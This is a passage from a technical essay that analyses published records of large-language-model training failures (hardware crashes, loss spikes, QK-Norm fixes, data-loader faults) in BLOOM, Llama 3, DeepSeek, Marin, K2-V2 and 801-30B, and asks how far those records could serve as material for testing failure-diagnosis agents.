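The people who watched the run are much better evidence. The slide's error probably comes from confusing BLOOM with the 104B model, whose trials did spike often and led to the embedding fix. Bekman and Hugging Face aren't fully independent sources, since he worked on BLOOM for the company, but the curves are public in BigScience's *tr11-176B-logs* and anyone can count the spikes. An evaluator who wrote an answer key from summaries would have got this wrong.

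The same slides cover Tsinghua's GLM-130B, which has a public log in English and Mandarin. According to the slides, its loss spikes became "increasingly frequent". Some recovered and others ended in NaN ("not a number", the value a computer returns when a calculation has no valid result). That would put GLM-130B closer to the 104B trials than to BLOOM. The BLOOM entry is a good reason to check the slides' account against the log before using it.

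### Dead GPUs, hangs and full disks

Most faults in the main run were hardware failures. Hugging Face reports one or two GPU failures a week on a new cluster of about 400 GPUs. The team saved a checkpoint every three hours, so a crash lost an hour and a half of training on average, and a spare server took over while the supercomputer's staff replaced the GPU. The team had originally specified a save every 250 steps, or about eight hours at full batch size, but shortened the interval after a crash one night lost several hours of work.

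The job used 48 servers, so one or two failures a week means each server failed about once every 24 to 48 weeks. Meta's hosts each failed once every nine or ten weeks, by the OPT paper's estimate. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Meta counted hosts removed from the job and some of those may have been healthy. But the gap is large enough that BigScience's servers probably did fail less often.

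Several stops lasted five to ten hours. Hugging Face attributes some to a deadlock bug in PyTorch, the framework the training code runs on, and others to full disks. Both are root causes, and an engineer can confirm a full disk in seconds. The hangs before the run began are less well explained. They appeared only when the job used 40 or more servers, and the team stopped them by making the program wait for each GPU operation to finish before starting the next. In theory this should have slowed training badly, but the engineers measured almost no effect. The specification gives no cause for the hangs, describing them only as "some complex hanging problem".

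One problem came from the scheduling software, which let only the person who had started a job stop it, although the engineers worked in shifts between Europe and western Canada. They wrote a kill switch that made the program check for a particular file before each step and, if the file was there, save a checkpoint and quit. This handled about 90% of the cases in which someone else needed to stop a job.

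The log also allows a check on the total time lost. By 28 June the model had read 325 billion tokens, and a full-size step of 2,048 sequences took about 105 seconds:

$$\frac{3.25\times10^{11}}{2{,}048\times2{,}048}\times105\ \text{seconds}\approx 94\ \text{days}.$$

The run had started 109 days earlier, so about 86% of the calendar time went into the finished model, against about 59% for OPT's run 12. The faults that Hugging Face describes account for perhaps two to four of the missing 15 days. The slower opening phase, when batches were small and the GPUs ran at about half speed, might account for another two or three. If 105 seconds per step was typical, that leaves a week or so that the published summary doesn't explain. Some of that time must have gone to saving checkpoints and restarting, and the log has the step times needed to find out.

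### Failed attempts with their curves

An agent given an extract from the OPT logbook reads the run as the engineer on shift described it. With the 104B trials, an evaluator can instead provide the recorded numbers up to any step, without the engineers' comments, so the agent has to notice the problem before explaining it. The team also left other raw material, such as 9 GB of files in BigScience's *tr8b-104B-debug2*, in folders labelled "emb-norm" with what look like step counts of 6,600 and 14,600. Apparently somebody was studying the size of the embedding at those points.

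The notes also list remedies that did not work, which teams rarely publish. This makes it possible to score an agent on advice it should not give, such as a longer warm-up for the 104B model, which the team tried without success. The recorded outcomes are safer to score than the recorded causes, because anyone can see from the curve whether the loss recovered after a spike, whatever the engineers believed about it.

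The 104B attempts all concern one problem on one model. They include at least eleven numbered experiments and a later series, and many of them probably failed for the same underlying reasons. Counting each as a separate incident would greatly overstate the size of the test. The main run adds a few dozen hardware crashes and a handful of longer stops, and for most of the crashes the right answer is to replace the GPU.

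## What can the Llama 3 and DeepSeek interruption figures tell an evaluator?

BLOOM's crashes happened on one cluster of about 400 GPUs, which is too small a sample to show how often hardware causes failures in general. Meta, DeepSeek and ByteDance have published counts from larger systems, which can help an evaluator decide which kinds of failure to include in a test and estimate how well an agent could score by guessing. An agent that always answered "hardware" would be right 45% to 85% of the time, depending on whose counts the evaluator used. Almost none of the counts come with enough detail about any single incident to build a task from it.

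### Llama 3's 419 unexpected stops

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights, on about 16,000 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of that run, in which the job stopped 466 times. Meta's engineers or their maintenance software had planned 47 of the stops, for reasons such as firmware upgrades and changes to the settings or the dataset. Meta sorted the other 419 by cause:

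| Meta's category | Stops | Causes, with the number of stops for each |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | 268 | 148 faulty GPUs, 72 main memory (HBM3), 19 on-chip memory (SRAM), 17 system processor, 6 silent data corruption, 6 thermal interface or sensor |
| Dependency | 56 | 54 software bugs, 2 listed only as "dependency" |
| Network | 35 | All switches or cables |
| Unplanned maintenance | 32 | All maintenance on a host |
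| Host | 21 | 7 network cards, 3 power supplies, 3 SSDs, 2 CPUs, 2 system memory, 2 IO expansion boards, 2 server chassis |
| Unknown | 7 | All NCCL watchdog timeouts |

Meta also prints each cause's share of the 419 stops. It gives faulty GPUs 30.1%, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The error is almost certainly in the percentage and not in the count, because every other share matches its count and the printed shares add up to only 94.9%. The error also lowers the GPU total in the text, where Meta attributes 58.7% of the stops to GPUs. That is the sum of the printed shares for GPU causes, but the counts give 268 stops, or 64%.

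Meta also attributes about 78% of the stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, a figure that is harder to reproduce. The GPU, network, host and unplanned-maintenance rows add up to 356 stops, or 85%. Without the network row, which Meta doesn't mention in its examples of hardware faults, the total is 321, or 77%. Meta may have made the same mistake here, or it may have meant something narrower by hardware. Later papers still copy the printed figures. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), which is about network links that drop out and come back, repeats both the 30.1% and the 78%.

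Meta says the table sorts interruptions by root cause, but a few of the labels belong to other stages of a diagnosis. Host maintenance is an action that people or software took on a machine, presumably in response to a suspected fault. A watchdog timeout is a symptom, and Meta reasonably put those seven stops under "unknown". "Faulty GPU", like the "lost GPU" entries in the OPT slides, identifies the broken part but doesn't explain why it broke.

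The counts show that Llama 3's servers weren't unusually unreliable. Its 16,384 GPUs, at eight per server, filled 2,048 servers, so 356 hardware stops in 54 days come to about one per server every 44 weeks. BLOOM's servers each failed about once every 24 to 48 weeks. Llama 3 stopped far more often than BLOOM mostly because it used over 40 times as many servers.

### Every 2.8 hours or every 3.6

The 54 days contain 1,296 hours, so the average time between stops depends on which stops one counts:

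$$\frac{1{,}296}{466}\approx2.8\ \text{(all)},\qquad \frac{1{,}296}{419}\approx3.1\ \text{(unexpected)},\qquad \frac{1{,}296}{356}\approx3.6\ \text{(hardware)}.$$

Some papers have treated every interruption of Meta's Llama 3 run as a failure. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta as reporting a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours, but that is the average time between all 466 stops, including those made only to change the dataset. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on keeping jobs running through interruptions, gives the run's mean time to failure as 2.7 hours, which is probably the same figure with the last digit cut off. *L4* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of failures on a cloud platform, calls all 466 stops failures.

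Counting all 466 of Llama 3's interruptions as failures makes little difference to someone choosing how often to save a checkpoint, because the best interval changes only with the square root of the time between failures. It matters more to an evaluator, because about a tenth of a test sampled from all 466 would be stops that nobody needed to diagnose.

Even the figures for planned stops are unclear. Meta writes that automated maintenance interrupted training at least once a day, but it reports only 47 planned stops in 54 days. These statements would agree if Meta was also counting the 32 stops for unplanned maintenance.

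### The three stops that needed people

Meta's engineers had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days, and the run still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Automation handled about 416 of the 419 unexpected stops, so if an evaluator scored agents on getting the job running again, an agent that did nothing would score about 99%.

The remaining three are probably the most interesting incidents in the set, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives only their number in its discussion of reliability. It says more about the engineers' tools, including a flight recorder that continuously keeps the latest messages between GPUs and saves them when a collective operation times out. The engineers needed it because a broken link between two GPUs in the same server often stalls the program partway through a calculation without a clear error. For machines that still worked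 but ran slowly, another tool ranked the most suspicious communications, and checking the top few was usually enough to find the slow machine.

"The Llama 3 Herd of Models" includes one small diagnosis. Training speed varied by 1–2% over each day, which Meta attributed to midday heat affecting how fast the GPUs run. An agent with the speed and temperature curves could plausibly work this out, but Meta gives only its conclusion.

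Meta saw few loss spikes while training Llama 3 and never had to step in to correct a divergence. The 419 stops therefore provide almost no information about divergence, the problem that troubled the OPT and 104B teams most. An evaluator who copied Llama 3's mix of failures would leave divergences out of the test.

### DeepSeek's reports

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published a lot about how it trains models but much less about how often training stopped. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training a model with 671 billion weights on 2,048 GPUs in less than two months. DeepSeek claims that it had no unrecoverable loss spikes and never rolled back training, but it doesn't give the number of interruptions alongside that claim.

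DeepSeek probably meant by "no rollbacks" that it never chose to return to an earlier checkpoint because of the loss. Taken literally, the phrase would mean that the job never crashed, since every crash sends a run back to its last checkpoint. That is hard to believe, because at Llama 3's rate a job on an eighth as many GPUs would stop unexpectedly about 52 times in 54 days. If DeepSeek meant only deliberate rollbacks, its claim is compatible with dozens of hardware failures.

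For OPT and BLOOM, a comparison between computing time and calendar time showed roughly how much of the run was lost. DeepSeek's figures don't allow this. It reports 2.664 million GPU-hours for the main training stage, which is exactly 14.8 trillion tokens at its stated rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion. The rate in turn matches the speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 GPUs in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a follow-up paper on hardware:

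$$\frac{2{,}048\times24}{0.2728}\approx180{,}000\ \text{GPU-hours per trillion tokens}.$$

So the total appears to be training speed multiplied by the amount of text, rather than measured elapsed time, and would be the same whether the run had stopped five times or fifty.

The follow-up paper describes DeepSeek's concerns about network links that drop out briefly, machines that crash, and errors that the memory's own checks miss, but it gives no counts for any of them. DeepSeek asks hardware makers for diagnostic tools to find the undetected errors, which suggests that its engineers had trouble finding them on their own.

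Counts do appear in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), on DeepSeek's earlier cluster of 10,000 A100 GPUs, but they cover the whole cluster and not any one run. The main table lists a year of Xid errors, which are numbered fault codes that Nvidia's driver writes to the system log:

| Type of error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Links between GPUs in a server | 5,521 | 42.6% |
| "Software causes" | 7,114 | 54.9% |
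| GPU memory errors | 277 | 2.1% |
| Other GPU failures | 58 | 0.4% |
| Total | 12,970 | 100% |

More than half of these errors, 7,114, have a software label, such as a program trying to use memory it shouldn't. But DeepSeek warns that corrupted memory can produce the same codes, so some of the 7,114 may be hardware faults. The errors are log messages, not stopped jobs, and one broken part may have produced many of them. A separate count of memory and network faults totals only 292 in six months.

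DeepSeek tried to catch bad machines before they did damage. A program tested every node each week, including every byte of GPU memory, and took the ones that failed out of service. Jobs saved a checkpoint about every five minutes, compared with every three hours for BLOOM, so a crash lost very little work. This is good engineering, but it also gives people less reason to investigate a crash. According to the paper, finding the root cause of a hardware failure is "still hard work for operation teams".

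The most useful detail for an evaluator is DeepSeek's brief remark that some calculation and memory errors got past the hardware's error checking and made the gradient norm spike or the loss explode, and that some models failed to converge at all. On the training curves, these errors would look like the OPT divergences. DeepSeek doesn't say how many there were or how its engineers told them apart from a bad learning rate.

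### Loss spikes in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek later ran into trouble with the loss. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers two models, the larger with 1.6 trillion weights, and describes "notable instability challenges". Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. The larger model's router picks six of 384. When the loss spiked, the engineers rolled back to an earlier checkpoint, but the spikes kept returning. They found that spikes always came with extreme values in the expert layers, and that the routing seemed to make these values worse.

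DeepSeek used two fixes. One limits certain numbers inside the model to the range −10 to 10. The other chooses the experts for each batch with a slightly older copy of the weights, so that the router and the rest of the model no longer change together. The second fix adds about 20% to the training time, so the system uses it only after a spike, when it rolls back a little way, trains with the fix for a while and then returns to normal training.

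An agent that recommended either fix would be giving sound advice, but the right diagnosis is harder to identify because DeepSeek writes that it doesn't yet have a full theoretical understanding of why the fixes work. The discussion of instability also doesn't include the number of spikes or rollbacks. *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a family of openly released models, reports 40 rollbacks in its largest run, 35 of them after a spike.

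### Failures across whole platforms

Wan and colleagues counted incidents in 778,135 training jobs at ByteDance over three months. They sorted the incidents by symptom, which is what an agent would see first. Of 55,365 incidents, 39,687 had a clear sign such as an error message, most often a CUDA error. Another 6,096 had no clear sign, and most of these were hangs. The other 9,582 were manual restarts, in which engineers stopped a job to change its code or data.

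The manual restarts are 17% of the total. Most shouldn't count as failures in a test, but some would be useful because the engineers also changed the code to deal with loss spikes. The table doesn't separate these changes from routine improvements.

The paper's text and table also give different counts here. The text gives 5,948 failures without a clear sign, 148 fewer than the table, probably because it leaves out the table's 148 incidents with NaN values. The text also gives 38,236 failures with a clear sign, 1,451 fewer than the table, and that gap has no such simple explanation.

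When quick checks don't find the faulty machine, ByteDance's system removes a whole group of suspects, because finding the exact one would leave thousands of GPUs idle. Training resumes quickly, but the records show which machines left the job and not which one was at fault, so they make a poor answer key for grading an agent's diagnosis.

Jiang and colleagues studied failures that people did investigate. They read 428 reports that users of a large cloud platform filed between May 2023 and April 2024, for jobs that used 941 GPUs or similar chips on average. About 74.1% of the failures happened after the repeated training steps had begun, and most of the rest happened during startup. Engineers had to go through the logs by hand to resolve 89.9% of cases.

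Users filed a report only when they needed help, usually after trying to fix the problem themselves, so easy failures rarely reached the sample. That is why the findings seem to contradict Meta's, which show that engineers hardly ever had to step in. The 428 reports are therefore more useful for deciding what a diagnostic task should be like, while Meta's table is better for estimating how often things break. The study found that hardware was the most common cause, followed by users' own mistakes, but the paper omits the proportions for privacy reasons. The reports would make good test material, but the paper includes only the totals and a few examples.

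### How well "hardware" scores

An evaluator should know what an agent can score without reading the evidence. The simplest such agent always answers "hardware":

| Source | What it counts | Number | Score for "hardware" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, by the counts | Unexpected stops in one run | 419 | 85% |
| The same, by Meta's own figure | Unexpected stops in one run | 419 | 78% |
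| Wan and colleagues | Three symptoms in jobs on over 2,000 GPUs | 92 | 49% at most |
| *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* | GPU error messages in a year | 12,970 | 45% or more |
| Jiang and colleagues | Failure reports | 428 | Withheld |

The ByteDance row comes from a smaller table in which the engineers sorted a month of incidents by cause as well as symptom. They attributed 45 of the 92 incidents to infrastructure and 47 to users' code. Infrastructure includes some software, such as the program that manages the network, so an agent that always answered "hardware" would be right 49% of the time or slightly less.

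That table also supports a better guess. Infrastructure caused 21 of the 26 hangs and three of the four NaN values, but only 21 of the 62 illegal memory accesses. An agent that answered "infrastructure" for a hang or a NaN and "user code" for a memory error would get 65 out of 92 right, or 71%, from the symptom alone. This rule would probably do a little worse on new incidents, since it was derived from the same 92. I would use it as the baseline if the symptom is in the case file, because any competent agent will know something like it.

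A high baseline makes real skill hard to see. If guessing gets a share $b$ of the answers right and the agent gets $a$, the part of the remaining gap that it closes is

$$s=\frac{a-b}{1-b}.$$

An agent that gets 90% right closes a third of the gap between guessing and a perfect score when guessing scores 85%, and about four fifths of it when guessing scores 49%. On 100 incidents, chance alone moves a score of around 90% by about three points either way, so an evaluator couldn't reliably tell it from 85%. That would take 150 to 200 separate incidents, far more than the OPT and BLOOM records can supply.

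Asking for a more exact answer makes a constant guess less effective. If the agent has to choose among Meta's 18 causes, always answering "faulty GPU" scores only 35%. An evaluator could also include equal numbers of hardware and other faults, which lowers the score for always answering "hardware" to 50%. But that mix doesn't match a real run, so a high score wouldn't show how often the agent would be right in practice.

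### Choosing the mix

Counts are most useful for deciding how many tasks of each kind to include, but the mix shouldn't necessarily match how often each failure occurs. At ByteDance, failures with a clear sign took about a minute to detect and two to 15 minutes to locate, while one hang took engineers over an hour and a half to diagnose by hand. Failures without a clear sign were 13% of the total, and if each took 90 minutes, they would account for 46% to 82% of the time spent on diagnosis. The true share is likely lower, because the 90 minutes comes from a single hang that was probably worse than usual. An evaluator who cares about saving machine time should still include many more hangs than their frequency suggests.

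These figures don't provide enough evidence to build a single test case. Meta's table lists seven stops due to network cards, but it gives no dates, error messages or curves for any of them, and it doesn't include what the engineers first suspected. An evaluator could invent a plausible network-card failure to fit the table, but the agent would then be diagnosing the evaluator's idea of a failure instead of a real one.

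## What do the open training records of 2025 and 2026 add?

Since 2025, a few open projects have published detailed accounts of single incidents, which the Llama 3 and DeepSeek counts lack. The most useful account for a test comes from Marin, an open lab that began at Stanford University. Its 32-billion-parameter model had repeated loss spikes in the summer of 2025. The team tried several remedies from the same checkpoint, so its record is better evidence of what worked than anything from 2022. K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, was released with an exact definition of a loss spike. The 801-30B team used AI agents for part of its diagnosis, but outsiders can check very little of that work.

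### Marin's loss spikes

Marin documents its experiments as they happen, including the failed ones. Its *Selected Experiment Reports* links experiments to a discussion on GitHub, a page of curves and a one-line conclusion. The 32B run has two written accounts. Marin began the first, *Marin 32B Spike Fixing*, alongside the curves on 25 June 2025, and the second is a longer retrospective with step numbers.

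Marin 32B copied the design of Llama 3 and reused the recipe from Marin's 8-billion-weight model. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), one researcher kept the run going on most days while working mainly on other projects. The loss spiked far more often than in the smaller model, but it recovered quickly each time. Because the curves were public, outsiders argued about them. Some told the team the run was doomed, and others thought the spikes were harmless as long as the loss returned to its earlier path.

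The retrospective gives these attempts to stop the spikes:

| Step | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56,400 | Gradient clipping threshold cut from 1.0 to 0.2 | Spikes continued |
| 72,200 | Updates clipped when they exceeded the recent average by two standard deviations | Spikes continued, perhaps milder |
| Before 80,000 | Such updates skipped altogether | Spikes continued |
| 80,000 | Optimizer's history rebuilt from the last good checkpoint | Stable for a few thousand steps, then spikes again |
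| 80,000 | AdamW exchanged for Muon, a newer optimizer | Spiked slightly later, then the loss climbed |
| 80,000 | QK-Norm added | Spikes stopped |

The Marin team switched from clipping gradients to clipping updates because it saw the size of the optimizer's update jump first, then the gradient norm, then the loss. But the first signal to move is only the earliest warning, like the loss scale in OPT's run, and clipping updates didn't remove the fault.

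The researcher also accidentally ran without the update filter between about steps 74,000 and 80,000, a mistake that an agent with the run's settings might catch. Marin thinks this may have contributed to the worse instability in that stretch. The run then hit what the team called the Bad Spike, which wasn't high, but the loss settled at a worse level afterwards. The first account gives no cause for it ("I dunno why").

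### Adding QK-Norm in mid-run

In attention, the model compares a query vector $q$ from one token with a key vector $k$ from another. The score is

$$s=\frac{q\cdot k}{\sqrt d}=\frac{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert\cos\theta}{\sqrt d},$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors and $\theta$ the angle between them. Nothing in this formula limits $\lVert q\rVert$ and $\lVert k\rVert$, so they can grow during training. Once the scores are very large, nearly all of the model's attention goes to a single token, and a small change in the weights can switch it to another one. QK-Norm rescales each query and key to the length $\sqrt d$ before the comparison, which keeps the score between $-\sqrt d$ and $\sqrt d$. In Marin's model $d$ was 128, so the limit was about 11, apart from a learned rescaling that most versions add. The rearranged attention calculation that failed in BigScience's 104B trials,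 by contrast, left the final score unchanged.

Marin switched to the design of Qwen3, another open model, which adds QK-Norm to Llama 3's design. It loaded the weights from step 80,000, kept the optimizer's state, and raised the learning rate from near zero again over 1,000 steps. The loss jumped once and then caught up with its old path. The first account says this took about 6.5 billion tokens, and the retrospective says about 10 billion. At 33.6 million tokens a step, those are roughly 190 and 300 steps, well inside the 1,000-step warm-up. A low learning rate tends to reduce the loss for a while, and Marin blames the warm-up for an overshoot before the loss settled slightly below its old level. The exact figure therefore matters less than how little progress the model lost, since even 10 billion tokens is under half a percent of what it had already read.

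This is unusually good evidence for a remedy. Three attempts started from about the same point, and only the one with QK-Norm lasted. The spikes did not return in the next 80,000 steps, as many as the model had taken before the change. That attempt also added a warm-up, and nobody ran the old design with only a warm-up added, but a 1,000-step warm-up is unlikely to have prevented spikes for 80,000 steps.

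The evidence about the cause is weaker. Marin's trial runs at 22 and 70 billion weights had been smooth without QK-Norm, and the retrospective notes that Meta trained larger Llama 3 models without it. Marin acknowledges that better settings might have been enough to fix the problem. An agent that blamed the learning rate could therefore be right, although it would have recommended a different fix from the one that worked.

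The choice of account also affects where an evaluator would start the case file. In Google's short version, persistent spikes appear around step 70,000 and "Nothing helped" until the new design. According to the retrospective, the first failed remedy came nearly 14,000 steps earlier, and the clipping did soften the spikes. A case file based on the short version would start too late and leave out the first attempted fix.

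### Two quieter faults at the end

Marin planned to finish with a cooldown, in which the learning rate falls and the share of high-quality text rises. The first cooldown had two faults that raised no error. Both are good test material because their symptoms don't fit the obvious explanation.

The first fault appeared on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, where Marin scored about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison. The team found that test questions were in the training data, which should have raised the score. But those copies were formatted differently from the questions in Marin's evaluation, and the model did badly on the unfamiliar notation. The team had already changed its code to exclude the file containing the test questions, but an older copy of the dataset was still on the cluster.

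The second fault was in the order of the text. Near step 190,000 the training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there, while the loss on separate validation text didn't move. If the model itself had become unstable, both should have changed, so the team suspected the data. Marin's program chose the position of the $x$-th piece of text in a dataset of $N$ pieces by the rule

$$p(x)=(ax+b)\bmod N.$$

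This visits every piece once and needs no stored list. But if $a$ is small, successive draws are close together. With $a=3$, for example, the program takes pieces 0, 3, 6 and so on from the same part of the same file, so a batch may contain only one kind of text.

Marin went back to step 160,000 and repeated the whole cooldown, about 1.07 trillion tokens, with a better shuffle, different mathematics data and the same learning-rate schedule. The shift in the loss did not return. The GSM8K score rose from 54.7 to 69.1, still below all four of the other models. Because the new mathematics data was also different in kind, the rise doesn't establish how much damage the leaked questions had done. The evidence that the old shuffle caused the shift in the loss is stronger, because that symptom was specific and disappeared, although the data changed at the same time.

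### What counts as a spike in K2-V2

Marin's team judged by eye whether a spike was bad. *K2-V2* (2025) instead gives a rule that a program applied during the run, which lasted 1.25 million steps and covered about 12 trillion tokens. At every step, the program looked at the loss over the last $w$ steps and raised an alarm only if

$$\min_{\text{last }w}L>T_{\min}\quad\text{and}\quad\max_{\text{last }w}L>T_{\max}.$$

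Suppose the lower threshold were 2.5, the upper one 4 and the window 50 steps. A jump to 8 that lasted five steps would fail the first condition, because the loss was normal for most of the window. A steady loss of 3 would fail the second. Only a loss that went high and stayed up would pass both. (These numbers are an illustration.)

The program ran two versions of this check. The looser one sent a warning to the team's chat, and the stricter one, which used a longer window, also stopped the job and restarted it from the last checkpoint. The loss spiked severely near step 464,000, and the system automatically restarted the job and notified the team. This was 37% of the way through the run, at the end of the period in which most of the spikes occurred.

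The team left narrow spikes alone because they usually corrected themselves and a rollback wastes computing time. It rolled back wide ones because it had seen them sometimes hurt the model's scores on later tasks. The policy is reasonable, but it depends on the two conditions separating harmful spikes from harmless ones. They seem to do so only roughly, since wide spikes did harm only sometimes.

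The rollback rule itself may have a gap. If the program saves a checkpoint every $I$ steps, it returns to

$$t_{\text{rollback}}=\left\lfloor\frac{t_{\text{spike}}}{I}\right\rfloor I,$$

the last multiple of $I$ before it detected the spike. But by then the loss has been high for at least $w$ steps. If the program saved a checkpoint during those steps, the rule would restart the run in the middle of the spike. This would be rare with a short window and widely spaced checkpoints, and the team may have guarded against it, since it describes returning to the last stable checkpoint. An agent with the thresholds and the checkpoint times could check.

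After the run, the team counted spikes in a different way. It compared each loss $y_t$ with the median $m_t$ of the previous 1% of the run, and divided the difference by the typical size of such differences:

$$z_t=\frac{y_t-m_t}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}_t}.$$

Here $\mathrm{MAD}_t$ is the median distance of recent losses from their running median, and the factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. Medians are useful because one earlier spike hardly moves them. Any step with $z_t$ above 5 counted as a spike. By this measure, most spikes came in the first 40% of training, especially the first 20%. The paper's summary of the run puts the unstable period at the first 30%. The rule flags single steps, so one wide spike could add many to the count.

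The count also included segments that the team had abandoned after a rollback, if they strayed far from the successful run. Without those segments, the published curve would make the run look more stable than it was. An evaluator who uses only a final, stitched-together loss curve has the same problem, because rollbacks remove the worst spikes.

K2-V2 includes little about what caused its spikes. The team links spikes in general to high learning rates and lag in the running averages of Adam-style optimizers. In small models, a badly chosen averaging time made spikes more frequent, and the team tuned that setting for the big run. Because there was only one full-size run, nobody can tell how many spikes this prevented.

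The promised release includes the weights, the complete training data and its composition, and the full training history. That is more than most teams offer, and outsiders could apply the spike definition to the curve themselves. The abandoned segments would be the most useful part for a test, but the team's description of the release doesn't specifically mention them.

### The load-balancing anomaly in 801-30B

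*No Second Run* presents its main infrastructure diagnosis in four stages, so it looks more like a ready-made task than the other records do. 801-30B is a mixture-of-experts model trained with a penalty for sending too many tokens to the same experts. The team measured this imbalance with MaxVio, the amount by which the busiest expert's load exceeds the average, divided by the average. A MaxVio of 14 means that the busiest expert handles 15 times the average load.

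The team ran two pilots before the main run, stopping them at 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. Agents scanning the metrics found that MaxVio was very low throughout the first pilot, which suggested that the penalty was too strong for experts to specialise. In the second pilot, layers 15 and 18 became badly unbalanced while the whole-model figure stayed normal.

To find the cause, the agents compared the curves with more than 130 versions of the infrastructure code and 106 settings. They narrowed it to a change in how the code calculated the penalty and the way that change interacted with the optimizer's state for some of the weights.

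To fix the problem, the team cut the penalty's strength from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-4}$ and the learning rate from $2.7\times10^{-3}$ to $5\times10^{-4}$, and moved the router from Muon to AdamW. The main run kept these settings and also calculated the penalty over the whole batch instead of small pieces of it, and exempted normalisation and bias weights from weight decay.

The fix delayed and reduced the imbalance but didn't remove it. At 3 trillion tokens, layer 15's MaxVio was about 5 in the main run, compared with more than 14 in the second pilot. But in the main run it rose sharply between about 2.2 and 6 trillion tokens and then stayed high.

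The attribution is hard to trust without the underlying data. A search through that many versions and settings will usually find something that changed at about the right time. The second pilot also already had the weaker penalty against imbalance, and that 100-fold reduction could itself have let layers 15 and 18 drift. The team acknowledges that it can't separate the effects of the several factors it changed together.

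It is also unclear whether the rising imbalance harmed the model. The team suggests it may be linked to the flattening of benchmark gains after about 6 trillion tokens, but the same paper shows that this flattening was only partly real. Between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens, the raw model's average score stayed near 61, while its score after a small amount of extra training on question-and-answer data rose from 65.3 to 66.8. An agent told that training had stalled would therefore be given a doubtful symptom to diagnose.

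### What the agents did and what people decided

The team lists five diagnoses that it completed with agents across the pilots and the main run:

| Area | Finding | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Load balancing | Experts balanced too evenly, or very unevenly in a few layers | Penalty calculated over the whole batch |
| Optimizer | Weight and gradient norms moved apart in different parts of the model | Muon and AdamW reassigned between the parts |
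| Data quality | Pilot models wrote advertisements, which remained in the training text | Stricter filters |
| Weight decay | Abnormal trends in the router's outputs | Normalisation and bias weights exempted |
| Data loader | Text order changed when a job resumed with a different number of data-parallel workers | Original order restored |

Some of these findings, such as norms that move apart and a router with odd outputs, are only symptoms that an engineer sees on a curve. The fixes suggest a cause without establishing it. The data-loader finding, by contrast, is an actual fault that occurred silently.

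The paper doesn't give the loader's code, but a simple example shows how such a fault can work. Suppose four data-parallel workers, each handling part of every batch, split 100 documents into four blocks of 25 and read their own blocks in order. After 40 documents, they have read the first ten in each block. If the job resumes with two workers, each has a block of 50. A loader that stores only the total treats the first 20 documents in each block as read and continues from documents 20 and 70 (counting from zero). The model then trains on 20 documents twice and skips another 20. The batch size is unchanged and the loss may look normal, so the fault can be found mainly by comparing the data order before and after the restart.

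The division of work between agents and people was clearest for faults in the data. Given only the prompt "deepseek", a pilot model wrote out what looked like a secret access key and then repeated a block of configuration text. Agents spotted such patterns, wrote detectors, ran them over 1,053 subsets of the data and traced the matches through more than 30 processing stages. In this case, they found badly cleaned configuration files in the code data. People chose which suspected faults to investigate first and approved or rejected each fix. For infrastructure faults, agents searched the metrics and code and proposed fixes, but the paper doesn't describe who approved them.

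The team completed the five diagnoses in about a month and estimates from its own experience that such work can take months without its system for sharing evidence. The estimate is plausible, since searching 130 code versions by hand is slow, but it doesn't measure how good the agents were. The team had no comparison team working without agents, and the paper doesn't give the hours people spent on each fault or the number of wrong leads the agents produced.

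A sixth diagnosis, outside this list, has better evidence. Adding only 10% of long texts could halve the training speed, and an agent traced the slowdown to uneven work between machines. The computation needed for attention grows roughly with the square of a document's length. One document of 262,144 tokens therefore needs about 64 times as much as 64 documents of 4,096 tokens, which have the same total length, and every machine has to wait for the slowest. The team grouped texts that needed similar amounts of computation. In a comparison of two runs with matching configurations on 256 GPUs, the new order was 2.26 times as fast.

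### Four points of comparison with 2022

For someone writing test cases, the newer records are not uniformly better than the older ones.

| Record | Public metrics | Public code | Failed attempts | Fix tested by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B (2022) | Plots | Yes | Yes, in brief notes | Rarely |
| BLOOM and its trials (2022) | Full logs | Yes | Yes, with curves | Rarely |
| Marin 32B (2025) | Full curves | Yes | Yes, with curves | Nearly, for QK-Norm |
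| K2-V2 (2025) | Full history promised | Toolkit promised | Counted from abandoned segments | One change to the learning rate |
| 801-30B (2026) | Plots | Not promised | Kept in-house | Optimizer choice and text order |

BigScience had already published its metrics, code and failures in 2022. Marin adds restarts from step 80,000, which come close to an experiment (last column). It had tested an earlier fault even more cleanly, by comparing otherwise identical runs with and without one extra term in the loss.

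K2-V2's isolated test compared two ways of ending the run, one with the learning rate falling to zero and one with it held at 1% of its peak. The overall size of the weights stopped changing in the first case and kept falling in the second. The team took the lack of change as a sign that learning had stalled. But weights barely move under a tiny learning rate whether or not anything is wrong, so the comparison is better evidence for keeping the rate above zero than for the team's explanation.

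The 801-30B team tested its choice of optimizer in four short runs with the same data. Using Muon for the experts and attention gave a score of 48.3, against 45.6 for AdamW throughout. One of the team's fixes, calculating the load-balancing penalty over the whole batch, made no clear difference to the score. Each setting had a single run, and these ended at about 0.6 trillion tokens, long before layer 15 became badly unbalanced in the main run, so they can't show whether that fix prevents the imbalance.

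The 801-30B record is the most relevant to whether agents can diagnose failures but the least usable as a test. The team has a system that stores attempted fixes and negative results, yet it promises to release only the weights and a set of fine-tuning data.

### Runs that anyone can watch

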